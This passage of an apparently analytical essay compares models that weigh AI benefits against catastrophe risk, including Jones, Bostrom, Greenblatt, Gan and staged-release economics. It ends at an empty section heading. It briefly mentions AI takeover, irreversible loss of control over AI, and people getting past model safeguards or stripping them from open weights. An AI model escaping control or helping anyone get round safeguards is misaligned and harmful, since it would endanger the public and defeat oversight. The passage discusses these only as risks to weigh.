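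The case against is stronger for a system that could kill millions of people. Most of the people at risk are not customers and cannot avoid the danger by choosing a different product. The developer also profits from wider release, and incommensurability makes this conflict of interest harder to detect. Outsiders can show that a company has chosen wrongly when the evidence clearly favours limited release, but inside the band the company can defend either choice, so it can pick the more profitable one and describe this as a judgement about openness. Fourie warns of a related danger, "regulatory gifting", in which well-meant policies weaken regulators' role to the advantage of the regulated companies. Fourie considers it most serious where the rules are non-binding principles.

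A public body could reduce this danger by setting the range of exchange rates, and a rule for choosing within it, before anyone knows which option the range and rule would favour for a particular system. The developer would supply the facts, apply the rule and publish the rate that its choice implies. For instance, it might have to say that it chose general release at p = 0.2% because it valued openness at more than 6,000 lives a year, a claim that others could dispute.

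## What do models that price AI catastrophe against AI benefits conclude?

Several writers have weighed the benefits of advanced AI against the risk of a catastrophe in one calculation to work out how much risk to accept. Their answers range from none to a 97% chance that everyone dies. Much of this spread comes from differences in what each model counts as a benefit and whose lives it includes. Most of the models deal with human extinction, a far worse disaster than the one in the running example, but they still use expected utility.

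### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everybody richer but might kill them all. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a risk d of extinction. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times today's level and the chance of having survived is e^(−dT). To keep things simple, the model has all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors keep the higher consumption for good. Being dead has a utility of zero. The society therefore chooses T to maximise:

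e^(−dT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

Here u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c, and today's consumption is 1. Running the AI a little longer adds utility at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. It also loses expected utility at the rate d × u(c), because everyone might die. The society should stop when the two are equal:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / d

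The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today. A value of a statistical life of $10 million, spread over 40 remaining years, makes a year worth $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000. If g is 10% and d is 1%, the right side is 10, so the society should run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

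How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Economists measure the rate of decline with a number called risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher when the value falls faster.

| | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of a year, u(c) | 6 + ln c | 7 − 1/c |
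| Value of a year of life | 6 + ln c | 7c − 1 |
| Consumption at which that value reaches 10 | 54.6 times today's | 1.57 times today's |
| Years of running the AI | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total chance of extinction | 33% | 4.4% |

These figures match the ones Jones reports. For the same AI with the same yearly risk, the acceptable chance of extinction is one in three in one column and about one in 23 in the other.

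The difference arises because utility in the second column is bounded. A year of life today scores 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7, so extinction would lose far more than growth could add. Jones considers the extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite overnight. With logarithmic utility, that would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing. With a risk aversion of 2, going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the limit falls to about 7%.

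The yearly risk matters greatly too. At 2% a year, g/d is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should never switch the AI on. Applying the formula to other values of d gives:

| Yearly extinction risk d | Logarithmic: years, total risk | Risk aversion of 2: years, total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% |
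| 1.6% | 2.5 years, 3.9% | 4 months, 0.6% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |

Moving from logarithmic utility to a risk aversion of 2 therefore lowers the accepted total risk about as much as raising the yearly risk from 1% to 1.6%. As the yearly risk gets smaller, the total risk accepted under logarithmic utility approaches 63%, while with a risk aversion of 2 it never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the yearly risk. A society that has settled on a risk aversion of 2 therefore knows roughly the most total risk it should accept, even without an estimate of the yearly risk, d.

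People with different incomes should also disagree about how much risk to accept, even if they know the same facts about the AI and have the same utility function. With a risk aversion of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept a total risk of about 11%, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept none.

The model also assumes that growth stops when the AI does, which overstates the benefit of running the AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year after the AI stops. With nearly logarithmic utility, this shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15 and cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

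### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones has a second model, in which the society decides once whether to adopt AI and faces all the extinction risk immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10%, and the death rate may also halve, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking:

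| | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic utility | 35% | 57% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| Risk aversion of 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives have this effect because they are the same kind of good that extinction takes away, so they don't lose value as people get richer. The model discounts future years by 2%, half for time and half for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate cuts the discount to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That alone justifies a risk of up to 25% (1 − 1.5/2), and faster growth justifies the rest.

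Giving more weight to future generations by discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and with fewer deaths there are more people alive at any time. The 91% therefore depends on the assumption that a larger population is better in proportion to its size.

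Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. The model also leaves out spending on safety, which Jones examines in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones calculates that if people value their lives as they do in other decisions, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average income. Spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases examined, even if future generations count for nothing. So even a society that would accept a 4% risk should spend a lot to reduce it.

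### A choice for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people alive now would gain from the launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He treats longer life as the main benefit. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die of something without superintelligence.

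The simplest version compares two life expectancies. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everybody might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which implies about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This condition holds for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would drop to 33%. The limit therefore depends mostly on the assumed gain in lifespan.

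Bostrom does not present 97% as an acceptable risk. He wrote in a reply to critics that the comparison shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy and ignores many important factors. The paper also leaves out future generations and matters it calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. It says its analysis does not by itself support any policy.

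Later versions allow people to wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting has a cost, because about 2.5% of the people now alive would die each year. If m₀ is the death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch and r the rate at which safety work reduces the danger, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The formula then gives a launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is down to 19%. By then, about a fifth of the people alive at the start would have died. Slow progress can justify an earlier launch at a much higher risk, because waiting achieves little. (For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as posted online shows a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

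Bostrom then adds three changes, one on top of another. The first discounts future years by 3% a year. The second makes life after a successful launch twice as good. The third gives each extra year somewhat less value than the one before, since few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying now. The middle column below gives the highest risk worth taking if safety never improves, and the last shows what happens in the case that starts at 50%:

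| Version | Highest risk worth taking without safety progress | Best launch from 50%, with the risk falling by a tenth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | After 9.4 years, at 19% |
| With discounting | 44% | After 11.3 years, at 15% |
| And life twice as good | 72% | After 6.7 years, at 25% |
| And extra years worth less | 61% | After 8.4 years, at 21% |

Discounting alone more than halves the limit in the middle column, although it does not measure how dangerous the system is. The last column changes less, because waiting lets people avoid the worst of the danger. More elaborate versions include safety tests and changing rates of progress, and usually favour a short pause once the system exists.

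Giving priority to the worse off generally favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a safer launch. For example, suppose an 80-year-old has 8 years left, a child has 75, and a successful launch would add 20 years to each life. On average, the 80-year-old gains if the risk of catastrophe is below 71%, while the child gains only if it is below 21%.

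The opposite conclusion follows if a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it, arguing that extra years seem unattractive now because old age brings illness and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it can't show how people would value living for many centuries.

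### Objections to the timing model

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper focuses on people alive today, which is surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Häggström calls the paper's statement of its own limits "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer anyone who finds the conclusions reckless by saying that they follow from only one perspective. Bostrom told other critics that earlier papers had explored the impersonal perspective, and that concern for existing people may be one component of a more complex and plausible view.

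That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but a government deciding on a launch also needs to consider the other components. Even a little concern for later generations changes the result considerably. One online critic proposed that people might give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of the future. In the case where the risk starts at 50%, they could then wait about 20 years instead of 9, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

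The same critic pointed out that, on the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is exactly as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option abhorrent, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the second option makes people's lives far more unequal. Both replies rely on values that the model leaves out, so they support the critic's view that life expectancy alone can't settle the matter.

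Häggström's other main complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone takes such a gamble, but would not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. Häggström also expects most people to refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but if it is right, a planner who launched anyway would be overriding people's wishes for their own supposed good. Bostrom allows for people's love of their relatives but argues that it roughly cancels out, because the old want more time for their grandchildren and the young want to save their grandparents, an argument that leaves out anyone who cares about people not yet born.

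Several critics doubt the figure of 1,400 years, because a superintelligence might cure ageing only for the rich, or leave people in conditions worse than death. Unequal access changes the simplest model's result less than one might expect. If only a tenth of people got the longer life and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the limit on acceptable risk would still be 77%. But the average doesn't reflect that the nine tenths who gained nothing would have no reason to accept any risk. Outcomes worse than death are a more serious problem, because the model gives its worst outcome a value of zero.

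Critics also complain that the paper does not estimate the chance that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer wait. He says less advanced AI might help produce one, but notes that progress has been slow so far. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 400, the best time to launch in the case that starts at a 50% risk would be after about 32 years, when the risk would be 1.7%. The 19% figure therefore depends on having no other way to live much longer, and research on ageing could be a good alternative to hurrying.

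### Open weights and biological weapons

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made an estimate much closer to a real release decision. Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than keeping those models closed behind good safeguards.

Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. Greenblatt thought open weights would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. Greenblatt calls the figure very uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many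 moderately competent people would try to cause a pandemic. A commenter calculated that epidemics since 1900 have killed the equivalent of about 2.4 million people a year at today's population, so Greenblatt's estimate would add about 4%.

If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the yearly cost is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large, and concluded that publishing the weights would do more harm than good if nothing else were at stake.

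However, Greenblatt also thought there was a roughly 30% chance that AI would eventually take over from humans, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. Outside research on open-weight models could make later systems safer, and open weights make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt judged that these effects probably saved more lives than the weapons would cost. Here is how much publication would have to reduce later deaths from AI to make up for one year's 100,000:

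| Share of humanity that later AI is expected to kill | Expected deaths among 8 billion people | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 1 part in 16,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 1 part in 800 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1 part in 80 |

The conclusion depends on whether open weights make later AI safer or more dangerous, and there is little evidence about that. With Greenblatt's 20%, publication seems easy to justify because the required reduction is so small. But open weights could also help outsiders build more capable AI sooner, as Greenblatt acknowledges, and if the overall effect were to raise later deaths by 1 part in 16,000, publication would cause another 100,000 deaths. The conclusion also depends on later AI being very dangerous. Greenblatt says that if people were going to handle future risks reasonably well, the deaths would probably not be worth it, and that the case for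 publication would be weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

The estimate also gives the same weight to a death that publication causes as to one it prevents decades later. If deaths caused by publication counted ten times as much, the reduction needed in the top row would be 1 part in 1,600. Greenblatt seems to take this distinction seriously, describing publication as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and declining to campaign for it. Greenblatt also says that a company publishing such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial, legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

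Even so, Greenblatt advises people who worry mainly about an AI takeover not to campaign against publication, partly because a fight with supporters of open weights would be politically damaging. That advice does not extend to more capable systems. Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research, survive and copy themselves without human help, or significantly advance weapons research. Meanwhile, governments could reduce the danger by requiring better checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

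### Comparing the models

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) helps to separate questions of value from questions of fact. It considers the survival of humanity as a whole, assuming that waiting makes the launch safer but exposes humanity to other dangers, such as nuclear war. Binder finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

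| Model | What it values | Whose lives count | Key parameter | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, growth only | Consumption | Everyone, now and later | How fast extra consumption loses value | 33% (logarithmic) or 4% (risk aversion of 2) |
| Jones, with fewer deaths | Consumption and longer life | Everyone, now and later | Fall in the death rate | 29% (risk aversion of 2) |
| Bostrom, now or never | Years of life | People alive now | Years gained | 97%, or 33% if the gain is 20 years |
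| Bostrom, with waiting | Years of life | People alive now | Speed of safety progress | 19%, if the risk falls by a tenth a year |
| Binder | Humanity's survival | All generations | Danger from other causes | A few percent |
| Greenblatt | Lives saved, sooner or later | People at risk now or from later AI | Effect of open weights on later AI | About 100,000 expected deaths a year |

Each percentage is the highest risk that someone with a particular set of values would accept, given some assumptions about the benefits. It is not an estimate of how dangerous AI is. A developer who quoted Bostrom's 19% to justify a launch would be assuming that only people alive now count.

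If one expert puts the starting risk at 50%, as in one of Bostrom's cases, and another puts it at 80%, the formula implies waits of 9.4 and 13.8 years. Both should launch when the risk falls to 19%, because the starting risk affects only the length of the wait.

Now suppose both experts care about humanity's survival instead, and that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. They should wait until another year of safety work would add less to humanity's chance of survival than the other dangers take away. That happens when the risk from AI is about 0.9%, after 38 years for the first expert and 42 for the second. Disagreeing about the starting risk shifts the launch date by about four years, while changing whose lives count shifts it by 28. The answer still depends on facts such as the size of the other dangers. If they carried a 1% chance of extinction each year, both experts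 should launch when the risk from AI is about 9%.

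## When is it better to wait or to release in stages?

In Bostrom's timing model, waiting is worthwhile because safety work makes the system less dangerous. Waiting can also be worthwhile if the danger stays the same but the developer uses the time to find out how large it is.

Suppose, in the running example, that the yearly chance of disaster, p, is equally likely to be 0.05% or 2%. The average is 1.025%, so general release has an expected score of 20,000 − 102,500 = −82,500 lives a year, and limited release scores 8,000 − 10,250 = −2,250. If the developer will never learn more, it should hold back. But suppose it will learn the true value of p after a year. If p is 0.05%, it can then switch to general release, which saves an expected 15,000 lives a year. If p is 2%, it can keep holding back. Since the two cases are equally likely, learning p saves an expected 7,500 lives in every later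 year.

### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), asked when to develop a wilderness if nobody yet knows how much people will value it. A preserved wilderness can still be developed later, but development can't be undone, so anyone who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to build than the average costs and benefits suggest, even if they don't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. The OECD defines this option value, which economists often call "quasi-option value", as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

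The benefits of an irreversible act therefore have to outweigh the loss of the choices it closes off, as well as its ordinary downsides. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case in AI. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 96% chance that p is 0.05% and a 4% chance that it is 2%. General release then has the best expected score, at +7,200 lives a year compared with +6,720 for limited release. Suppose also that the system will be useful for ten years, that open weights would do exactly as much good and harm as a hosted general release, and that tests will reveal p after the first year whatever the developer does.

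| Choice in the first year | First year | Next nine years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | +7,200 | +64,800 | +72,000 |
| Wait, then publish only if p is 0.05% | 0 | +129,600 | +129,600 |
| Release on the developer's servers, then switch off if p is 2% | +7,200 | +129,600 | +136,800 |

Publishing at once gains 7,200 lives in the first year but gives up the chance to stop, which is worth 64,800 lives over the following nine years. A hosted release keeps that chance and saves lives in the meantime, so the developer has no reason to wait. Option value is therefore mostly a reason to avoid irreversible steps, and it supports delay only when every way of releasing the system is hard to undo.

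Later economists found that the result is less general when people choose how much to do rather than just whether to act. Waiting also has irreversible effects, such as the death of a patient during the delay.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting to learn more before release is difficult when most of the information comes from use. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described this dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

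Language models in schools may be a similar case. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that it may be impossible to remove them even if they prove to harm learning. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct, since they can't rely on foresight. For an AI developer, that might mean signing one-year contracts with hospitals and making sure doctors can still work without the system.

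### Learning by testing and learning by use

If p is equally likely to be 0.05% or 2%, the best choice for the first year depends on how the developer can find out which it is. The table shows each option's total score over ten years, assuming that the developer knows p after the first year if it can learn it at all:

| Choice in the first year | If testing reveals p | If only use reveals p |
|---|---|---|
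| Hold back | +67,500 | 0 |
| Limited release | +65,250 | +65,250 |
| General release | −15,000 | −15,000 |

If testing is enough to reveal p, the developer should hold back, because it would learn nothing more from a limited release, which would lead to an expected loss of 2,250 lives. If only use reveals p, a year of limited release is worth that loss even if the system will be useful for just one more year. If the system will be useful for ten more years, limited release would be worth trying even with only a 1 in 30 chance of revealing p.

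But the developer can't learn p from a year of use if the only evidence is whether a disaster happens. Under limited release, the yearly chance of disaster is 0.2% even if p is 2%, so a year without one is almost certain whether p is 2% or lower. The developer would need about 240 such years to conclude that limited release saved more lives than it lost.

Near misses are much more informative. Suppose that monitoring would detect 1,000 serious but failed attempts for every disaster. Under limited release, it would then detect an average of two attempts a year if p is 2%, but only one every 20 years if p is 0.05%. A year without any would lower the chance that p is 2% from 50% to about 12%, and the average p to about 0.29%. At that average, limited release is the best option. A developer that plans to learn from use therefore needs to know beforehand which warning signs it could detect, and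 how often they would appear if the system were dangerous.

### How fast should a new technology spread?

Economists who disagree about the best pace for AI often make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, sectors abandon it where they can, but some are stuck with it. People learn only as time passes, so each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming, however few sectors have switched.

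A sector should switch once the extra output from doing so exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster that year, multiplied by the chance of being stuck and by the discounted value of everything the sector would then lose. In the main example, people start with a 20% belief that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and each sector that has switched has a 50% chance of being stuck. The damage is between one and five times what the sector produces with the new technology. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Here is what the formula gives for two versions of the new one:

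| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start slowly and then speed up. The better technology should spread more slowly in the long run, for two reasons. The model assumes that more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger share of the total benefit, so a short delay costs relatively little. (If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.)

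The slow pace of adoption depends heavily on how slowly people learn. If a coming disaster would arrive in two years on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption of the slower-growing technology in under 12 years. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their results and note that early use might also teach people something.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a model in which people learn only from use. It has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, and if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the share adopted. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but also damage of 4 if AI is harmful. If the planner could learn nothing, it should adopt when the chance of harm is below 25%. If it learns from use and can withdraw AI afterwards,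 full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 4μ in the first period and 1 − μ in the second, where μ is the chance of harm. The total is positive up to 40%, so learning justifies adoption that would otherwise be too risky. (The general formula in Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign where its own derivation leads to a plus, and would give 67% here.)

If adoption is irreversible, the planner should move towards the middle. At a 20% chance of harm, the planner would adopt fully if it could learn nothing, but should now start with two thirds. At 27%, it would not adopt at all without learning, but should now start with about 45% to find out more. Gans also adds learning in a laboratory to the same model, which gives four cases:

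| Source of learning | If adoption can be reversed | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt more at first | Optimists adopt less, and some pessimists adopt more |
| Testing | No change | Optimists adopt less, and pessimists don't change |

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly about where knowledge comes from. Neither assumption fits every harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when the product behaves the same way in use as in the test, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For example, a test can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not whether pupils stop trying once everyone has a chatbot.

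Assessing the risk that AI helps someone make a pathogen involves both kinds of learning. Testers can measure whether a model helps novices complete harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, but developers can learn only from actual use how many people try to misuse the model and how often they get past its safeguards. A developer should test first, because a bad enough result makes it unnecessary to learn about misuse from actual use.

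### Rules for a regulator who knows less

A developer usually learns about its system before a regulator does, and may want to continue when society would be better off if it stopped. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that gives the regulator the best worst-case result across all the ways the developer might learn. The rule they find charges a fixed fee for taking part, doesn't tax further development, and sets a hard cap on how far development may go.

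The fee doesn't grow with development, so it doesn't affect a developer's decision to stop after bad news. In the model, the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, so if the developer wants to stop, the regulator should agree. The cap limits a developer who is slightly too optimistic. If harms are rare and extreme, each year without one makes the developer a little more confident, though never confident enough to satisfy a regulator with the same evidence. Under a simple tax on each unit of development, the developer could keep going until the losses were enormous. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the cap as its own beliefs change.

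*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both from use and from the passage of time. The rule that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a developer can scale up in each period and changes with new evidence. In the model, society is never worse off if a developer goes slower than the limit, because the developer does so only to keep the option of stopping after bad news. The speed limit is also the only rule of this kind that a regulator would still want to enforce later.

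These are strong results about the form of a rule, but they don't determine how fast is too fast. To set the limit, the regulator first has to work out the path it would choose itself, which requires probabilities that experts dispute. Like maximin, the rule also guards against the worst case however unlikely it is, so it may hold back a developer who is learning quickly and honestly.

### What delay costs

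The first drawback of delay is losing the system's benefits in the meantime, and this loss is larger when the system is probably safe. Suppose p has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 2% and is otherwise 0.05%. Waiting a year before publishing the weights would mean an expected 14,805 lives lost, while knowing p would save only about 180 lives in each later year. It would take 82 years for the lives saved to equal the lives lost.

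A rival can also make the information useless. If another company will release an equally dangerous system to everyone in a year regardless of what the developer does, a developer that spends that year testing will learn p too late to prevent anything. Waiting then gives up a year of benefits and protects people for a year at most.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much safety research a lab must complete before a rival catches up. The model follows the lab from when AI fully automates software engineering until AI outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. A regulator promises that the monthly chance of a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of control over AI, will stay below a ceiling, and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late. The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts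 the chance of catastrophe at 75% if the lab spends 18 months at full speed.

Without added protection, the final model's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan infers from the group's judgements, each halving would take 2.9 months even with all the lab's computing power, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The lab has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan infers, no rule would let the lab keep both promises.

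Gan proposes spending the first year entirely on safety research and then following the original development schedule. This works if productivity is at least 69% of the inferred value. The lab's computing power quadruples during that year, so it can follow the same schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. That includes all of the value from the first two years, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily.

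The figures depend on the 75% estimate and on an untested guess about safety research. But the calculation shows why two pauses of the same length can have very different results. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows at half the usual rate during a pause if all computing power goes to customers, but at more than twice the usual rate if the capability researchers' computers go to safety work.

### What a useful pause must produce

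A pause can help by making the system safer or by producing evidence, which has value for the decision only if it could change it. Suppose p is again equally likely to be 0.05% or 2%, and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time in either case. If the system passes, the chance that p is 2% falls to 20% and the average p to 0.44%, so the developer should choose limited release, which scores +3,600. If it fails, the developer should hold back. The test is therefore worth 1,800 lives in each later year, about a quarter of what knowing p for certain would be worth.

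A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing here, because even after a pass the average p is 0.83% and the developer should hold back, as it would have without the test. So before pausing, the developer should write down which release option each result would lead to. If every plausible result leads to the same option, the developer needs a better test or a different use for the time.

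Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues for slower progress on these grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that risk prevention needs time to catch up with AI's abilities, and that companies must use the time well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. These include a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company can use a much stronger model to help build the next one, and an agency could extend that wait. Amodei opposes a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

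The proposal restricts one internal use of a model, so research continues with the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland supports the proposal but wants a longer wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model from the same forecasting group and find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months.

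Gan's scenario allows a rough estimate. At the usual level of effort, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of the later danger, so four extra months would remove about 29% and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 63%. If safety research were half as productive, four months would remove only about 16% of the danger. Waiting four months would do more good if the company moved people and computers to safety work, or if testers used the time to find faults that would otherwise have gone into the next model. Sixty days is long enough for outsiders to try to break a model's safeguards, but much too short to see whether its users lose skills.

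### When small stages are informative

In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users or a weaker version and expands if nothing goes wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview. This works best for harms that are fairly common, appear quickly and affect one user at a time. If a medical system gives dangerous advice to 1 user in 10,000, the developer has a 90% chance of missing the fault in a trial with 1,000 users, but only a 5% chance in a trial with 30,000.

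The same arithmetic helps set the size of the next stage. If 30,000 users come to no harm, the true rate of harm could still be nearly 1 in 10,000, so going straight to 100 million users could harm 10,000 people. Expanding to 300,000 users first could harm about 30 people at that rate, and would almost certainly reveal the fault. Each stage should be large enough to reveal harms that would matter in the next one, but small enough that the developer could accept the harm if it occurred.

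The choice of early users matters as much as their number. A developer that admits only vetted hospitals keeps most criminals out, which is why limited release is safer in the running example. But it learns little about what criminals would do with general access. The earlier calculation about near misses was based on the assumption that vetting removes exactly 90% of the danger. If it removes 99%, a quiet year of limited release is very weak evidence about general release. Paying skilled testers to behave like attackers can provide some of the missing information, but not how many real attackers there are.

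Some harms appear only when nearly everybody uses a system. A chatbot may help a few students learn faster, but make exams worthless once students across a whole country use it. Gans makes a similar point about social media algorithms, which can look harmless at first but change behaviour more widely once everyone uses them. Releasing a system one region at a time would reveal more about such effects than adding the same number of users across the world, because the system could become common enough in one place to change how people behave.

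| Harm | Would a small hosted stage reveal it? | Could the developer still respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice to 1 user in 10,000 | Yes, with tens of thousands of users | Yes, by fixing or withdrawing the system |
| Criminals getting past the filters | Only if people like them have access | Yes, while it controls access |
| Doctors losing skills | Probably not for years | Only partly, because retraining takes time |
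| Users removing safeguards from open weights | No, unless testers try it themselves | Not after publication |
| A very rare pandemic | Almost certainly not, except through near misses | Too late for the first one |

A release can also be staged by use. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is better to start in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and to bar use in the most dangerous ones until more time has passed. Companies may prefer a different order, because the most harmful use can be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI that spreads disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

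Moving from a hosted system to open weights is different from adding more users, because it removes the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. A successful hosted stage shows only that the model is safe enough with those controls in place. Before publishing the weights, the developer needs evidence about the model without them, including what skilled people can make it do after further training. The developer also needs a much larger margin for error, because it can't go back to the hosted stage.

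## What changes when several developers can each decide to release?

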